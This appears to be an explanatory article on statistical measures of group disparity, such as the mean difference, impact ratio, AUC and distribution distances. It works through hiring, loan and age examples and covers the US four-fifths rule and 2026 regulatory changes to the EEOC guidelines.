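# Measuring disparities between groups: mean difference, impact ratio, odds ratio, mutual information and correlation for binary, categorical and numeric attributes

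## What an absolute measure is, and the kinds of attribute it must handle

An absolute discrimination measure expresses in a single number how much outcomes differ between groups of people. It compares people using a protected attribute, which is a personal characteristic such as sex, ethnicity or age whose influence someone wants to check. The outcome, often called the "target variable", might be whether a person got a job or what interest rate a bank charged them. The measure is called "absolute" because it leaves out qualifications, income, credit history and anything else that might explain the outcome. The term doesn't refer to absolute value, and some of these measures can be negative.

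The data are a list with one row per person and two columns, one for the protected attribute and one for the outcome. Often the protected attribute splits the list into a protected group, which is suspected to be at a disadvantage, and a general group for comparison. If the outcome also has only two values, the list reduces to four counts, the numbers of people accepted and rejected in each group. The arithmetic is the same whether the outcomes are past human decisions or a predictive model's current outputs.

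There are five main absolute measures. The mean difference is the gap between the two groups' average outcomes. The impact ratio divides the share of one group that receives the favourable outcome by the share of the other group that does. The odds ratio does the same with the odds of that outcome. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing the protected attribute reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Correlation measures how closely the protected attribute and the outcome follow a straight line.

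A statistical disparity does not necessarily amount to discrimination (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*), so none of these numbers establishes discrimination in the legal sense. Under European Union law, a neutral-looking practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage may be objectively justified, and the courts decide whether it is. However, a disparity can lead a court to presume discrimination, and the employer or lender then bears the burden of proof.

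### Four families of measure

*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) divides the available measures into four families. Statistical tests, the oldest family, indicate whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would readily produce. Absolute measures give the size of the difference. Conditional measures give the size of the difference that remains among people who are alike in some accepted respect, such as education. Structural measures give the share of individuals who appear to have received a different decision because of their group.

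Absolute measures turn up inside much of the rest, which is why Žliobaitė analyses them most closely even though she advises against relying on them alone. The usual test for a difference of means, for example, computes

t = (ȳ₀ − ȳ₁) / (σ √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)),

where ȳ₀ and ȳ₁ are the average outcomes of the general and the protected group, n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups, and σ is the pooled standard deviation of the outcomes. The numerator is simply the mean difference. The denominator scales it by the variation to expect from chance, so a trivial gap can pass the test in a very large sample and a serious one can fail it in a small one.

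Conditional measures depend on absolute ones. Some apply an absolute measure within each stratum of similar people, and others subtract the part of the overall mean difference that a legitimate factor explains. *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, therefore treats conditional measures as an extension of absolute ones.

The link to structural measures is looser. In situation testing, the analyst takes a member of the protected group, finds the most similar people in each of the two groups, and flags the case if the acceptance rates of the two sets differ by more than a chosen threshold. This difference is a mean difference computed over only those neighbours. Consistency, another structural measure, compares each person with neighbours from any group, so it does not compare the groups with each other.

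### Binary, categorical, ordinal and numeric variables

The measures an analyst can use depend first on the kinds of values the two variables hold. A binary variable has two possible values, such as hired and rejected. A categorical variable, such as ethnicity, has several values in no particular order. An ordinal variable has ordered values, but the distances between them are not defined. In Žliobaitė's example, a bank assigns its customers to a gold, silver or bronze programme, and nobody can say whether the step from bronze to silver equals the step from silver to gold. With a numeric variable, such as age or an interest rate, the differences between values are meaningful.

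Whether an attribute is binary, categorical or numeric depends partly on how it is recorded. A file can hold age in years, in bands, or as "under 40" and "40 and over". *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) divides skin tone, which varies continuously, into groups. Analysts can also merge attributes, so that two sexes and five ethnic categories become one categorical variable with ten values. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, warns that categories can do harm if they are too coarse, too fine, misleading or inaccurate. Grazioso and colleagues add that merging multiplies the number of groups, many of which then contain too few people for a reliable rate.

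Žliobaitė requires the outcome to be polar, meaning that some of its values are better to receive than others. A loan is better than no loan, gold is better than silver, and an interest rate of 3% is better than one of 5%. If no value is better than another, people may be treated differently, but nobody is treated worse, so on her account there is no discrimination to measure. Protected attributes such as sex, ethnicity and age do not need to be ranked in this way.

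Polarity is easy to overlook because it is obvious in the standard examples. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) includes an analysis of weekly working hours by gender, with a marked effect around the full-time cut-off, where women are substantially less likely than men to work more than 40 hours. Whether that puts women at a disadvantage depends on whether long hours count as income and advancement or as lost free time, which can't be determined from the data on gender and hours alone. For categorical and ordinal outcomes, the same paper introduces a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each value. This requires more information than polarity, because to average outcomes such as gold and silver, the analyst must specify how much better gold is than silver, not just that it is better.

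Most research uses the simplest combination, a binary attribute and a binary outcome. Žliobaitė noted this in 2015, and Grazioso and colleagues still described it as the general assumption in the literature in November 2026, although credit tiers, triage levels and academic results all have more than two values.

### Independence as the zero point

To measure a departure one needs a point to measure from. For absolute measures that point is independence, the state in which the outcome has the same distribution whatever the value of the protected attribute. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of a software library, states the condition for numeric predictions as

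P(outcome ≥ z | attribute = a) = P(outcome ≥ z), for every a and every z.

This means that for any threshold z, every group has the same share of people at or above it. Grazioso and colleagues list independence as one of three standard criteria of group fairness. The other two, separation and sufficiency, also involve the true outcome that a model tries to predict, such as whether a borrower repays. That outcome is a third column of data, so a measure that uses only two columns cannot test either criterion.

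When the outcome is independent of the attribute, every absolute measure that is defined for the data takes its neutral value, but some measures can also take that value without independence. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, a neutral value does imply independence, because independence then means only that the favourable rates are equal. With numeric outcomes, two groups can have the same average while one group's outcomes cluster around it and the other's lie far to either side. With a numeric attribute, the best-fitting straight line may be flat even though the outcome falls and then rises as the attribute increases. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* notes that the requirement that a model's output should not depend on the attribute is usually expressed mathematically as a requirement of equal expected outputs.

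The measures differ in their neutral value and in which direction indicates a disadvantage. The table below includes the area under the curve (AUC), which is related to the five main measures. The AUC is the chance that a random member of the general group has a higher outcome than a random member of the protected group, with ties counting half.

| Measure | Order of comparison | Neutral value | Protected group worse off, if higher outcomes are better |
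|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | general minus protected | 0 | above 0 |
| Impact ratio | protected divided by general | 1 | below 1 |
| Odds ratio | general divided by protected | 1 | above 1 |
| AUC | general higher than protected | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Mutual information | none | 0 | above 0, as also when the general group is worse off |
| Correlation | depends on the numbers that stand for the groups | 0 | above or below 0, depending on those numbers |

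Two of these conventions often cause trouble. The first is that the impact ratio and the odds ratio run in opposite directions, so the same disadvantage pushes the impact ratio below 1 and the odds ratio above 1. Žliobaitė's preprint is inconsistent on this point. Its formula puts the general group's odds on top, so the ratio goes to infinity when discrimination is greatest, but its table of limits gives 0 for that case. The second applies when a lower outcome is better, as with interest rates. The mean difference and the AUC then read in reverse, and a mean difference above 0 means that the protected group pays less.

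### Which measures accept which variables

Žliobaitė also tabulated the kinds of variable to which each measure applies. The table below gives her marks for the five measures and the AUC. A tick means that the measure applies directly, and a tilde means that a straightforward extension exists, such as comparing several groups pair by pair. A dash means that she left the cell empty.

| Measure | Attribute: binary | Attribute: categorical | Attribute: numeric | Outcome: binary | Outcome: ordinal | Outcome: numeric |
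|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | directly | by extension | – | directly | – | directly |
| Impact ratio | directly | by extension | – | directly | – | – |
| Odds ratio | directly | by extension | – | directly | – | – |
| Mutual information | directly | directly | directly | directly | directly | directly |
| Correlation | directly | – | directly | directly | – | directly |
| AUC | directly | by extension | – | directly | directly | directly |

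Most of the empty cells follow from the definitions. Ratios of rates and odds need a yes-or-no outcome, so an interest rate must be split at a cut-off before either ratio applies. The mean difference cannot be calculated for ranks such as gold, silver and bronze, but the AUC can, because it uses only their order. Correlation needs numeric values for both variables, and ethnic categories have no natural numeric values. Measures that compare groups do not apply to a continuous attribute because it does not divide people into groups. A later paper, *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025), also finds difference-based measures inapplicable to such attributes. It notes that researchers have turned instead to maximal correlation, the highest correlation obtainable after transforming both variables freely, which is hard to estimate accurately. The table has no column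 for an outcome with unordered categories, presumably because such an outcome is not polar.

The marks come from the 2015 preprint. Žliobaitė published a journal version, *Measuring discrimination in algorithmic decision making*, in 2017. *Fairness Measures: Datasets and Software for Detecting Algorithmic Discrimination* draws on the journal version and describes the mean difference and the impact ratio in the same terms as the preprint, so at least those two definitions appear to be unchanged.

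A tick guarantees only that the formula will produce a number from variables of that type. *Machine learning fairness notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) notes that Žliobaitė's only criterion of applicability was the type of variable, and adds others, including whether the groups differ in their underlying rates, the consequences of a wrong decision, and whether a regulation prescribes a particular standard. Mutual information has a tick in every column, but after a simulation Žliobaitė recommends against using it to quantify discrimination. Simple arithmetic on small cases can show where a measure fails to respond to a disparity.

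### Three small cases

The next three cases are invented, and each describes a whole population, so there is no sampling error. Independence fails in all three, but in different ways.

**Hiring.** An employer considers 100 applicants from the general group and 100 from the protected group. It hires 60 from the general group and 40 from the protected group. The attribute and the outcome are both binary, and being hired is the favourable outcome. If the employer had filled the same 100 jobs independently of group, it would have hired 50 from each.

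**Loans.** A bank lends to two groups of equal size. Everyone in the general group pays 5% interest. In the protected group, half the borrowers pay 3% and the other half pay 7%. The attribute is binary and the outcome is numeric, with lower rates better. Rate and group are not independent, because a borrower's rate completely determines which group the borrower is in. Yet half the protected group pays a lower rate than the general group, and half pays a higher one.

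A lender has equal numbers of customers aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and charges everyone of the same age the same rate.

| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 8% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Here both variables are numeric, and age determines the rate exactly. There is no protected group until someone chooses an age cutoff, and the measured disparity depends a good deal on that choice. A cutoff at 40 would separate the younger customers, who pay 8% and 6%, from the older ones, who pay 6% and 8%, but the customers who pay least are exactly 40.

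## Mean difference: the gap between group averages

The mean difference is the general group's average outcome minus the protected group's:

d = ȳ₀ − ȳ₁

For a yes-or-no decision, analysts record the favourable outcome as 1 and the other as 0. Each group's average is then the share of its members who received the favourable outcome, so the mean difference is the gap between the two groups' favourable rates, p₀ − p₁. In the hiring example, the employer hired 60% of the general group and 40% of the protected group, so d = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Analysts can average numeric outcomes directly, and the mean difference is in the outcome's own unit, such as dollars of salary or percentage points of interest.

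With a binary outcome, d lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means the protected group has the higher favourable rate. d equals 1 only if everyone in the general group succeeds and everyone in the protected group fails. The number of jobs or loans available often makes this impossible, so the normalised difference divides d by the largest value it could take given that number.

### The gap as a number of people

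For binary outcomes, d can be read as a number of people. A value of 0.20 means that for every 100 protected applicants, the employer hired 20 fewer than it would have at the general group's rate. This assumes the employer could have made 20 extra hires. If it had exactly 100 jobs to fill, only 10 of them would have gone to different people under equal hiring rates.

The gap is the same whether the analyst counts acceptances or rejections. The employer rejected 60% of the protected group and 40% of the general group, so the gap is again 0.20. Some early research counted rejections. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) draws a set of measures from existing laws and regulations and computes each from the numbers of people granted and denied a benefit in each group. Žliobaitė lists the mean difference as one of these measures,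 under the name "slift_d". *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2012) calls it the "risk difference", defines it as the protected group's denial rate minus the general group's, and notes that UK law mentions it.

That second paper looks for discrimination in niches, which are combinations of characteristics within which a protected group fared worse. It uses the German credit dataset, a public file of 1,000 bank customers classed as good or bad credit risks. The risk difference in the most extreme niche was 0.589. The gaps across the whole file are much smaller. Bantilan (2018), in *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, found a mean difference of 0.075 between men and women, so about 23 more of the 310 women would have counted as good risks at the men's rate. A small overall gap can exist alongside a large one in a subgroup, such as people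 borrowing to buy a car. However, 0.589 is the largest of more than a thousand results, some from as few as 20 matching records, so chance probably accounts for part of it.

Bantilan's software reports a 95% confidence interval with every mean difference. For sex, the interval runs from 0.013 to 0.136. For foreign workers compared with citizens, the mean difference is 0.199 and the interval runs from 0.049 to 0.349. This interval is wide because the file contains only 37 citizens.

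Another early version is the "discrimination score" that Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer defined in 2010. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) calls it the Calders-Verwer score and illustrates it with census records in which about 30% of the men and 11% of the women had a high income, a gap of 0.19. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats each characteristic as a separate piece of evidence, was trained on these records to predict who had a high income. The gap in its predictions was 0.34. Without the sex column, the gap was still 0.28, because other columns carry information about sex. The paper attributes the increase to the tendency of learning algorithms to discard rare patterns, since women with high incomes were a small minority of the records. The mean difference makes it easy to compare data with predictions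 because it has the same meaning for both.

The sign matters when correcting a model. Bantilan trained a model on the German credit data whose predictions had a mean difference of 0.092 by sex. He then applied a method that overrides the model's least certain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. The mean difference became −0.040, so the corrected model slightly favoured women. The absolute value alone would have suggested that the model still disadvantaged women, but less than before.

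### Current names and signs

Most software now calls the measure the "statistical parity difference" or the "demographic parity difference". AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, uses the first name and keeps "mean difference" as an alias. Its function computes the gap from a model's predictions if the user supplies them, and from the recorded outcomes otherwise. Fairlearn and PyTorch's *DemographicParityDifference* use the second name.

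The formulas differ even though the names are interchangeable. AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, so the hiring example gives −0.20. *Conscientious Classification* also subtracts from the protected group's rate. Fairlearn and PyTorch subtract the lowest rate from the highest. This works for any number of groups, but the result is never negative and doesn't show which group is worse off.

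| Source | Order of subtraction | Hiring example | Same example with the two rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Žliobaitė | general minus protected | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| AIF360 | protected minus general | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fairlearn and PyTorch | highest minus lowest | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A published figure of 0.20 therefore needs a note on which rate was subtracted from the other. Fairlearn's function also supports only classification, so a user with numeric outcomes has to compare the averages separately.

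### Numeric outcomes and the problem of units

For numeric outcomes, the size of d depends on the unit. A gap of half a percentage point in interest rates is 0.5 if the file records 5% as 5, and 0.005 if it records 5% as 0.05. On a $200,000 loan, the same gap is about $1,000 a year. All three figures are correct, but none can be compared with a gap in salaries or waiting times to see which is larger.

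The standardised mean difference, which psychologists know as Cohen's d, removes the unit by dividing the mean difference by the pooled standard deviation σ:

standardised mean difference = (ȳ₀ − ȳ₁) / σ, where σ = √[((n₀ − 1)s₀² + (n₁ − 1)s₁²) / (n₀ + n₁ − 2)]

Here n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes, and s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations within the groups. The numerator and denominator have the same unit, so a value of 0.5 means that the averages lie half a standard deviation apart, whether the outcome is in dollars or days. The standardised difference does not grow with the sample size, unlike the statistic of the usual test for a difference of means, which also contains σ.

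Dividing by the pooled standard deviation assumes that both groups have roughly the same spread, which Žliobaitė lists among the assumptions of the test. If the bank in the loans example adds one percentage point to every protected borrower's rate, everyone in the general group still pays 5%, while half the protected group pays 4% and half pays 8%. The averages are 5% and 6%, so d = −1 percentage point. The standard deviation is 0 in the general group and 2 in the protected group, and with large groups of equal size the pooled value is about 1.41. The standardised difference is then −0.71. Dividing by the protected group's own standard deviation would give −0.50, and dividing by the general group's would give no result because it is 0.

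A wide spread within a group can also hide part of the disparity. If the bank charged half the protected group 2% and the other half 10%, the average would still be 6% and the gap still one point, but the standardised difference would halve to −0.35, even though pricing within the protected group had become more erratic. It is safer to report the gap in both its original unit and standardised form, along with the spread of each group.

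### Equal averages, different treatment

In the original loans example, the protected group's rates of 3% and 7% average to 5%, the same as the general group's rate, so d = 0 even though no borrower in one group pays the same rate as any borrower in the other. The two-point discounts cancel the two-point surcharges. Standardising the difference doesn't reveal the disparity, because 0 divided by any positive spread is still 0.

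This can happen in trained models as well as in constructed cases. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, trained a neural network to predict employment from US census data and penalised it for any difference between the average scores of men and women. The averages became almost equal, but the distributions of scores still differed visibly. In their small numerical example, one group has four scores of 0.4 and one of 0.9, and the other has six scores of 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so the mean difference is 0, even though four of the five people in the first group score below everyone in the second.

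Han and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using the mean difference to measure departures from demographic parity, their term for independence. Their objection is sound for testing independence, but it has less force if the question is whether one group pays more on average. In the loans example neither group does, and the mean difference of zero correctly shows this. The literature on numeric predictions increasingly treats the two questions separately. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) lists "equal mean" and "statistical parity" as different criteria, and Fairlearn defines parity over whole distributions but mentions comparing averages as another way to think about it.

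### AUC: comparing ranks

The AUC replaces amounts with order. With Y₀ and Y₁ for the outcomes of random members of the general and the protected group, its formula is

AUC = P(Y₀ > Y₁) + ½ P(Y₀ = Y₁).

Machine-learning papers more often use the AUC to describe how accurately a model's scores separate two classes, such as borrowers who repay and borrowers who default. Here the same calculation compares the general group with the protected group, and the desired value is 0.5 instead of 1.

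The AUC can be calculated for an ordinal outcome, such as status in a customer programme. Suppose a bank gives half the general group gold status and half silver, and half the protected group silver and half bronze. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the person from the general group has gold, and therefore ranks higher, with probability 0.5. That person has silver and the other has bronze with probability 0.25, and both have silver with probability 0.25. Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875.

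For binary outcomes the AUC is the mean difference on another scale. The person from the general group has the higher outcome when that person succeeds and the person from the protected group fails, with probability p₀(1 − p₁). They tie when both succeed or both fail. So

AUC = p₀(1 − p₁) + ½[p₀p₁ + (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)] = ½ + ½(p₀ − p₁) = 0.5 + 0.5d.

In the hiring example this gives 0.36 + ½(0.24 + 0.24) = 0.60, which is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20. For yes-or-no decisions, the AUC adds no information to the mean difference, so Žliobaitė left it out of her simulations of them.

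Comparing every pair of people is slow in a large dataset. It is faster to rank all the outcomes from lowest to highest, giving tied people their average rank, and add up the general group's ranks. If the sum is R₀, then AUC = [R₀ − n₀(n₀ + 1)/2] / (n₀n₁). The version in Žliobaitė's preprint omits the division by n₀n₁. In the hiring example, the 100 rejected applicants share rank 50.5 and the 100 successful ones share rank 150.5, so R₀ is 11,050. Subtracting 5,050 leaves 6,000, which must be divided by 10,000 to get the AUC of 0.60.

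With numeric outcomes, the AUC can show a disparity when the mean difference is zero, and vice versa. In the numerical example from Han and colleagues, the group averages are equal, but a random member of the second group outscores a random member of the first with probability 0.8. The AUC is well away from 0.5 because a single score of 0.9 can offset four low scores in an average but counts for only one person in a ranking. Conversely, if everyone in the general group pays 5% interest, while half the protected group pays 4% and the other half 10%, the AUC is 0.5 even though the protected group pays two percentage points more on average.

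In the loans example, both measures take their neutral value. A general borrower pays more than half of the protected borrowers and less than the other half, so the AUC is 0.5. The Mann–Whitney test, which uses the same ranks to test whether two distributions are identical, also fails to detect the difference, because its statistic equals the value expected if they were identical.

### Distances between whole distributions

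To detect the difference in the loans example, a measure has to compare the groups at more than one point. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance starts from the cumulative distribution F(t), the share of a group with an outcome of t or less, and takes the largest gap between the two groups at any t:

KS = maximum over t of |F₀(t) − F₁(t)|.

| Share of borrowers paying at most | 3% | 5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
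| General group | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Protected group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The distance is 0.5, which is also the largest gap in rates that any split of the outcome into "cheap" and "expensive" could produce. If cheap means 4% or less, half the protected group has a cheap loan and nobody in the general group does. If it means 6% or less, everyone in the general group has one and only half the protected group does. The binary mean difference is −0.5 with the first definition and 0.5 with the second, so the choice of cut-off determines which group appears disadvantaged.

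Han and colleagues make a similar point about model scores with four people, two from each group. The scores are 0.35 and 0.55 in one group and 0.45 and 0.65 in the other. With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, one person in each group is accepted and the gap is 0. If the threshold rises to 0.6, only the person with 0.65 is accepted and the gap is 0.5 (the paper prints 0.67, apparently a slip). So a college or bank that adjusts its threshold from year to year can create a gap without changing its model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance covers all thresholds at once. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) uses it to measure disparity in all its experiments with numeric predictions.

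It does not reflect how far apart the outcomes are, however. If the protected borrowers paid 4.9% and 5.1% instead of 3% and 7%, the distance would still be 0.5. The Wasserstein distance does take account of this. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, describe it as pairing the values of two distributions and measuring how far apart the paired values are. For numbers on a line, the best pairing matches equal percentiles: the lowest-paying tenth of one group with the lowest-paying tenth of the other, and so on up. If Q(u) is the outcome at percentile u, the distance in its simplest form is

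W₁ = average over u of |Q₀(u) − Q₁(u)|.

In the loans example, everyone in the general group pays 5%, while half of the protected group pays 3% and the other half pays 7%. The gap between the groups is two points at every percentile, so W₁ is 2 percentage points. If the protected group's rates were 4.9% and 5.1%, W₁ would be 0.1 percentage points.

The mean difference failed here because it averages the same gaps with their signs, and +2 and −2 cancel. W₁ is therefore never smaller than the absolute value of the mean difference, and the two are equal when one group is at or above the other at every percentile. Han and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality for scores between 0 and 1. One of the two measures they propose as replacements, the area between the groups' cumulative curves, equals W₁.

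Wang and colleagues allow a model's predictions to differ between groups, as long as the Wasserstein distance between any two groups stays within a limit that the user sets. A limit of 0 requires identical distributions. They consider three forms of the distance. W₁ is the average gap, W₂ is the root-mean-square gap, which gives large gaps more weight, and W∞ is the largest gap at any percentile. All three equal two points in the loans example. In general, a limit on W₁ permits a large gap for a few people if the rest are close together, whereas a limit on W∞ does not.

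Both distances are the same whichever group is worse off, so they have to accompany the mean difference, not replace it. In the hiring example, each equals 0.20, the mean difference without its sign. Like the mean difference, the Wasserstein distance is in the unit of the outcome, so a gap in dollars can't be compared directly with a gap in days. And because neither distance can be negative, random variation in small samples pushes both above 0 even when the groups are treated identically.

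*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites earlier work that used the Mann–Whitney, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein statistics for this purpose. It proposes instead to train a classifier to tell the groups apart and use its AUC to measure how well it succeeds. In the loans example, where the plain AUC is 0.5, a flexible classifier would learn that a rate of 5% means the general group and any other rate means the protected group, so its AUC would be 1.

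### Cutting a numeric attribute into groups

The mean difference d subtracts one group's average from another's, but a numeric protected attribute such as age does not divide people into two groups. Treating each age as a group would not solve this, because a file with 50 ages would have 50 averages. If ages were recorded to the day, almost every person would be a group of one.

The usual solution is to split people into two groups at a cutoff. Pedreschi and colleagues, for example, include "senior people" among the protected groups in the German credit data, alongside foreign workers and women who are not single. In the age example, where the rates are 8%, 6%, 5%, 6% and 8% from age 20 to age 60, the result depends on the cutoff. In the table, the younger customers are the general group and the older ones are the protected group.

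| Older group | Younger group's average rate | Older group's average rate | Mean difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and over | 8.00% | 6.25% | 1.75 |
| 40 and over | 7.00% | 6.33% | 0.67 |
| 50 and over | 6.33% | 7.00% | −0.67 |
| 60 and over | 6.25% | 8.00% | −1.75 |

With a cutoff at 40, customers under 40 pay on average 0.67 points more than the rest, so the lender appears to favour older people. With the same rates but a cutoff at 50, customers aged 50 and over pay on average 0.67 points more than the rest, so the lender appears to favour younger people. The result reverses because the 40-year-olds pay the least and lower the average of whichever group they are in. If the analyst leaves them out and compares the two younger ages with the two older ones, both averages are 7% and the mean difference is 0.

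More elaborate measures do not remove the problem, because they compare the same two groups. The AUC is 0.67 with the cut at 40 and 0.33 with the cut at 50, so it reverses too. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.33 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.67 points with either cut. These distances have no sign to reverse, but they also don't show that the lender charges both the youngest and the oldest customers more than those in the middle.

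Sometimes a law that protects people above a certain age determines the cutoff. The mean difference then shows whether people above that age pay more on average than people below it. In other cases the analyst can choose the cutoff after looking at the data, and in this example that choice alone can make either group appear disadvantaged. Reporting the result for several cutoffs, as in the table, makes such a choice visible.

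## Impact ratio: one group's rate divided by another's

The impact ratio uses the same two favourable rates as the mean difference but divides one by the other:

r = p₁ / p₀

Here p₁ is the protected group's rate and p₀ is the general group's. In the hiring example, r = 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, so applicants from the protected group were two-thirds as likely to get a job as applicants from the general group. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and 0 means nobody in the protected group succeeded. The ratio has no upper limit. If nobody in the general group succeeded, the denominator is 0 and the ratio is undefined.

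The ratio measures a relative shortfall, not a number of people. Hiring rates of 4% and 6% give the same ratio as rates of 40% and 60%, 0.67, but the gap is two percentage points instead of 20.

Other names for the measure include "disparate impact", "adverse impact ratio" and "selection rate ratio". Many versions divide the lower rate by the higher, whichever group each belongs to, so the result never exceeds 1 but doesn't show which group is worse off. If the employer had hired 60% of the protected group and 40% of the general group, p₁/p₀ would be 1.5, while the lower rate divided by the higher would still be 0.67.

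### The four-fifths rule

The ratio is best known from US employment law, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but excludes a disproportionate share of a protected group, even if the exclusion is unintentional. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The doctrine goes back to a 1971 Supreme Court decision, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026).

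In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). The Guidelines' four-fifths rule compares each race, sex or ethnic group with the one that the employer selects at the highest rate. If a group's own selection rate is below 80% of that top rate, federal enforcement agencies generally treat the shortfall as evidence of adverse impact.

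Four-fifths of 60% is 48%, so the employer in the hiring example would have had to hire eight more protected applicants to satisfy the rule. If it had only 100 jobs to fill, it could have satisfied the rule by giving five of them to protected applicants instead of applicants from the general group. Hiring 55 people from the general group and 45 from the protected group gives a ratio of 0.82, while hiring 56 and 44 gives 0.79, which is just below the required 0.8.

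The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for regulators. Courts apply a different test, under which a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. As Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) describe it in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, the plaintiff must first show a statistical disparity and link it causally to the employer's practice. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity, and the parties may dispute whether a less discriminatory alternative would have worked.

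Even the statistical step involves choices beyond computing the ratio. If women complain that New York City hires too few of them as firefighters in Brooklyn, the comparison could be with the population of the whole city or of Brooklyn alone. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. Courts also give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and the two can easily disagree. The table below compares the hiring example with a smaller and a larger employer. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from those expected if both groups had the same chance of success. If they did, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

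| Applicants in each group | General group hired | Protected group hired | Impact ratio | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 48% | 0.96 | 8.0 |

The smallest employer fails the four-fifths rule because of a difference of two hires, which chance could easily produce. The largest passes by a wide margin, although chance is as unlikely to produce its disparity as the one in the hiring example.

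### How the rule became a metric

Computer scientists adopted the rule in a simplified form. Watkins and colleagues trace it to a definition that Michael Feldman and colleagues published in 2015, under which a dataset "has disparate impact" if the minority's favourable rate is at most 0.8 times the majority's. This definition treats a low ratio as disparate impact itself, whereas the agencies would generally regard it as evidence. It also extends a rule about race, sex and ethnicity in employment to any yes-or-no outcome and any two groups, and it divides by the majority's rate instead of the rate of the most selected group.

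The new denominator can change the result. Suppose an employer hires 60% of a minority group and 40% of the majority. The 2015 formula gives 1.5, which is above 0.8, so the data pass. Under the Guidelines the minority's rate is the denominator because it is the highest, and the majority's ratio of 0.67 fails. Some software deals with this by accepting only ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, the reciprocal of 0.8. (Watkins and colleagues print the upper limit as 1/(1 − 0.8), which is 5 and must be a slip.)

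In February 2022 Watkins and colleagues examined seven software tools for measuring fairness and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. One of the six, Aequitas, also applied the band from 0.8 to 1.25 to other quantities, such as the false positive rate. Two others had customers in finance, although Watkins and colleagues found no evidence that any field outside US federal employment law had adopted the rule. The seventh tool, Fairlearn, suggested no threshold, and Watkins and colleagues mention a data scientist who looked for one there and took the 80% figure from AIF360 instead.

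They object mostly to the name and the threshold. A ratio of two rates is a good description of data, but a user who sees a program print "disparate impact: 0.67" may draw a legal conclusion that the calculation can't support. They ask researchers to stop using the legal term for the metric.

### The Guidelines in 2026

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel found the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they "contemplate liability based on disparate effects alone" and push employers towards decisions based on race (quoted in Mealey's *Justice Department Says EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Are 'Unconstitutional'*, 2026). The EEOC's chair had requested the legal opinion after an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority. According to the Justice Department, plaintiffs must show that a specific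 practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative that would reduce them.

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute (their essay's abstract is in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). Watkins and colleagues' account of court practice supports them on the first point, since a low ratio has never been enough to establish liability. The opinion's other argument, about pressure on employers, is harder to answer this way, because an employer that wants to avoid an investigation has a reason to stay above 0.8 whatever a court would eventually decide. The employer in the hiring example could get above 0.8 by reassigning five jobs according to group.

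Federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), successor to the Civil Service Commission, removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July. On 16 October the EEOC and the Justice Department each sent a rescission of the Guidelines to the White House for review. Both were still pending on 21 October, according to the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results*, which listed no equivalent action by the Department of Labor. In its published agenda, the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, but the law firm Ogletree Deakins calls such dates aspirational.

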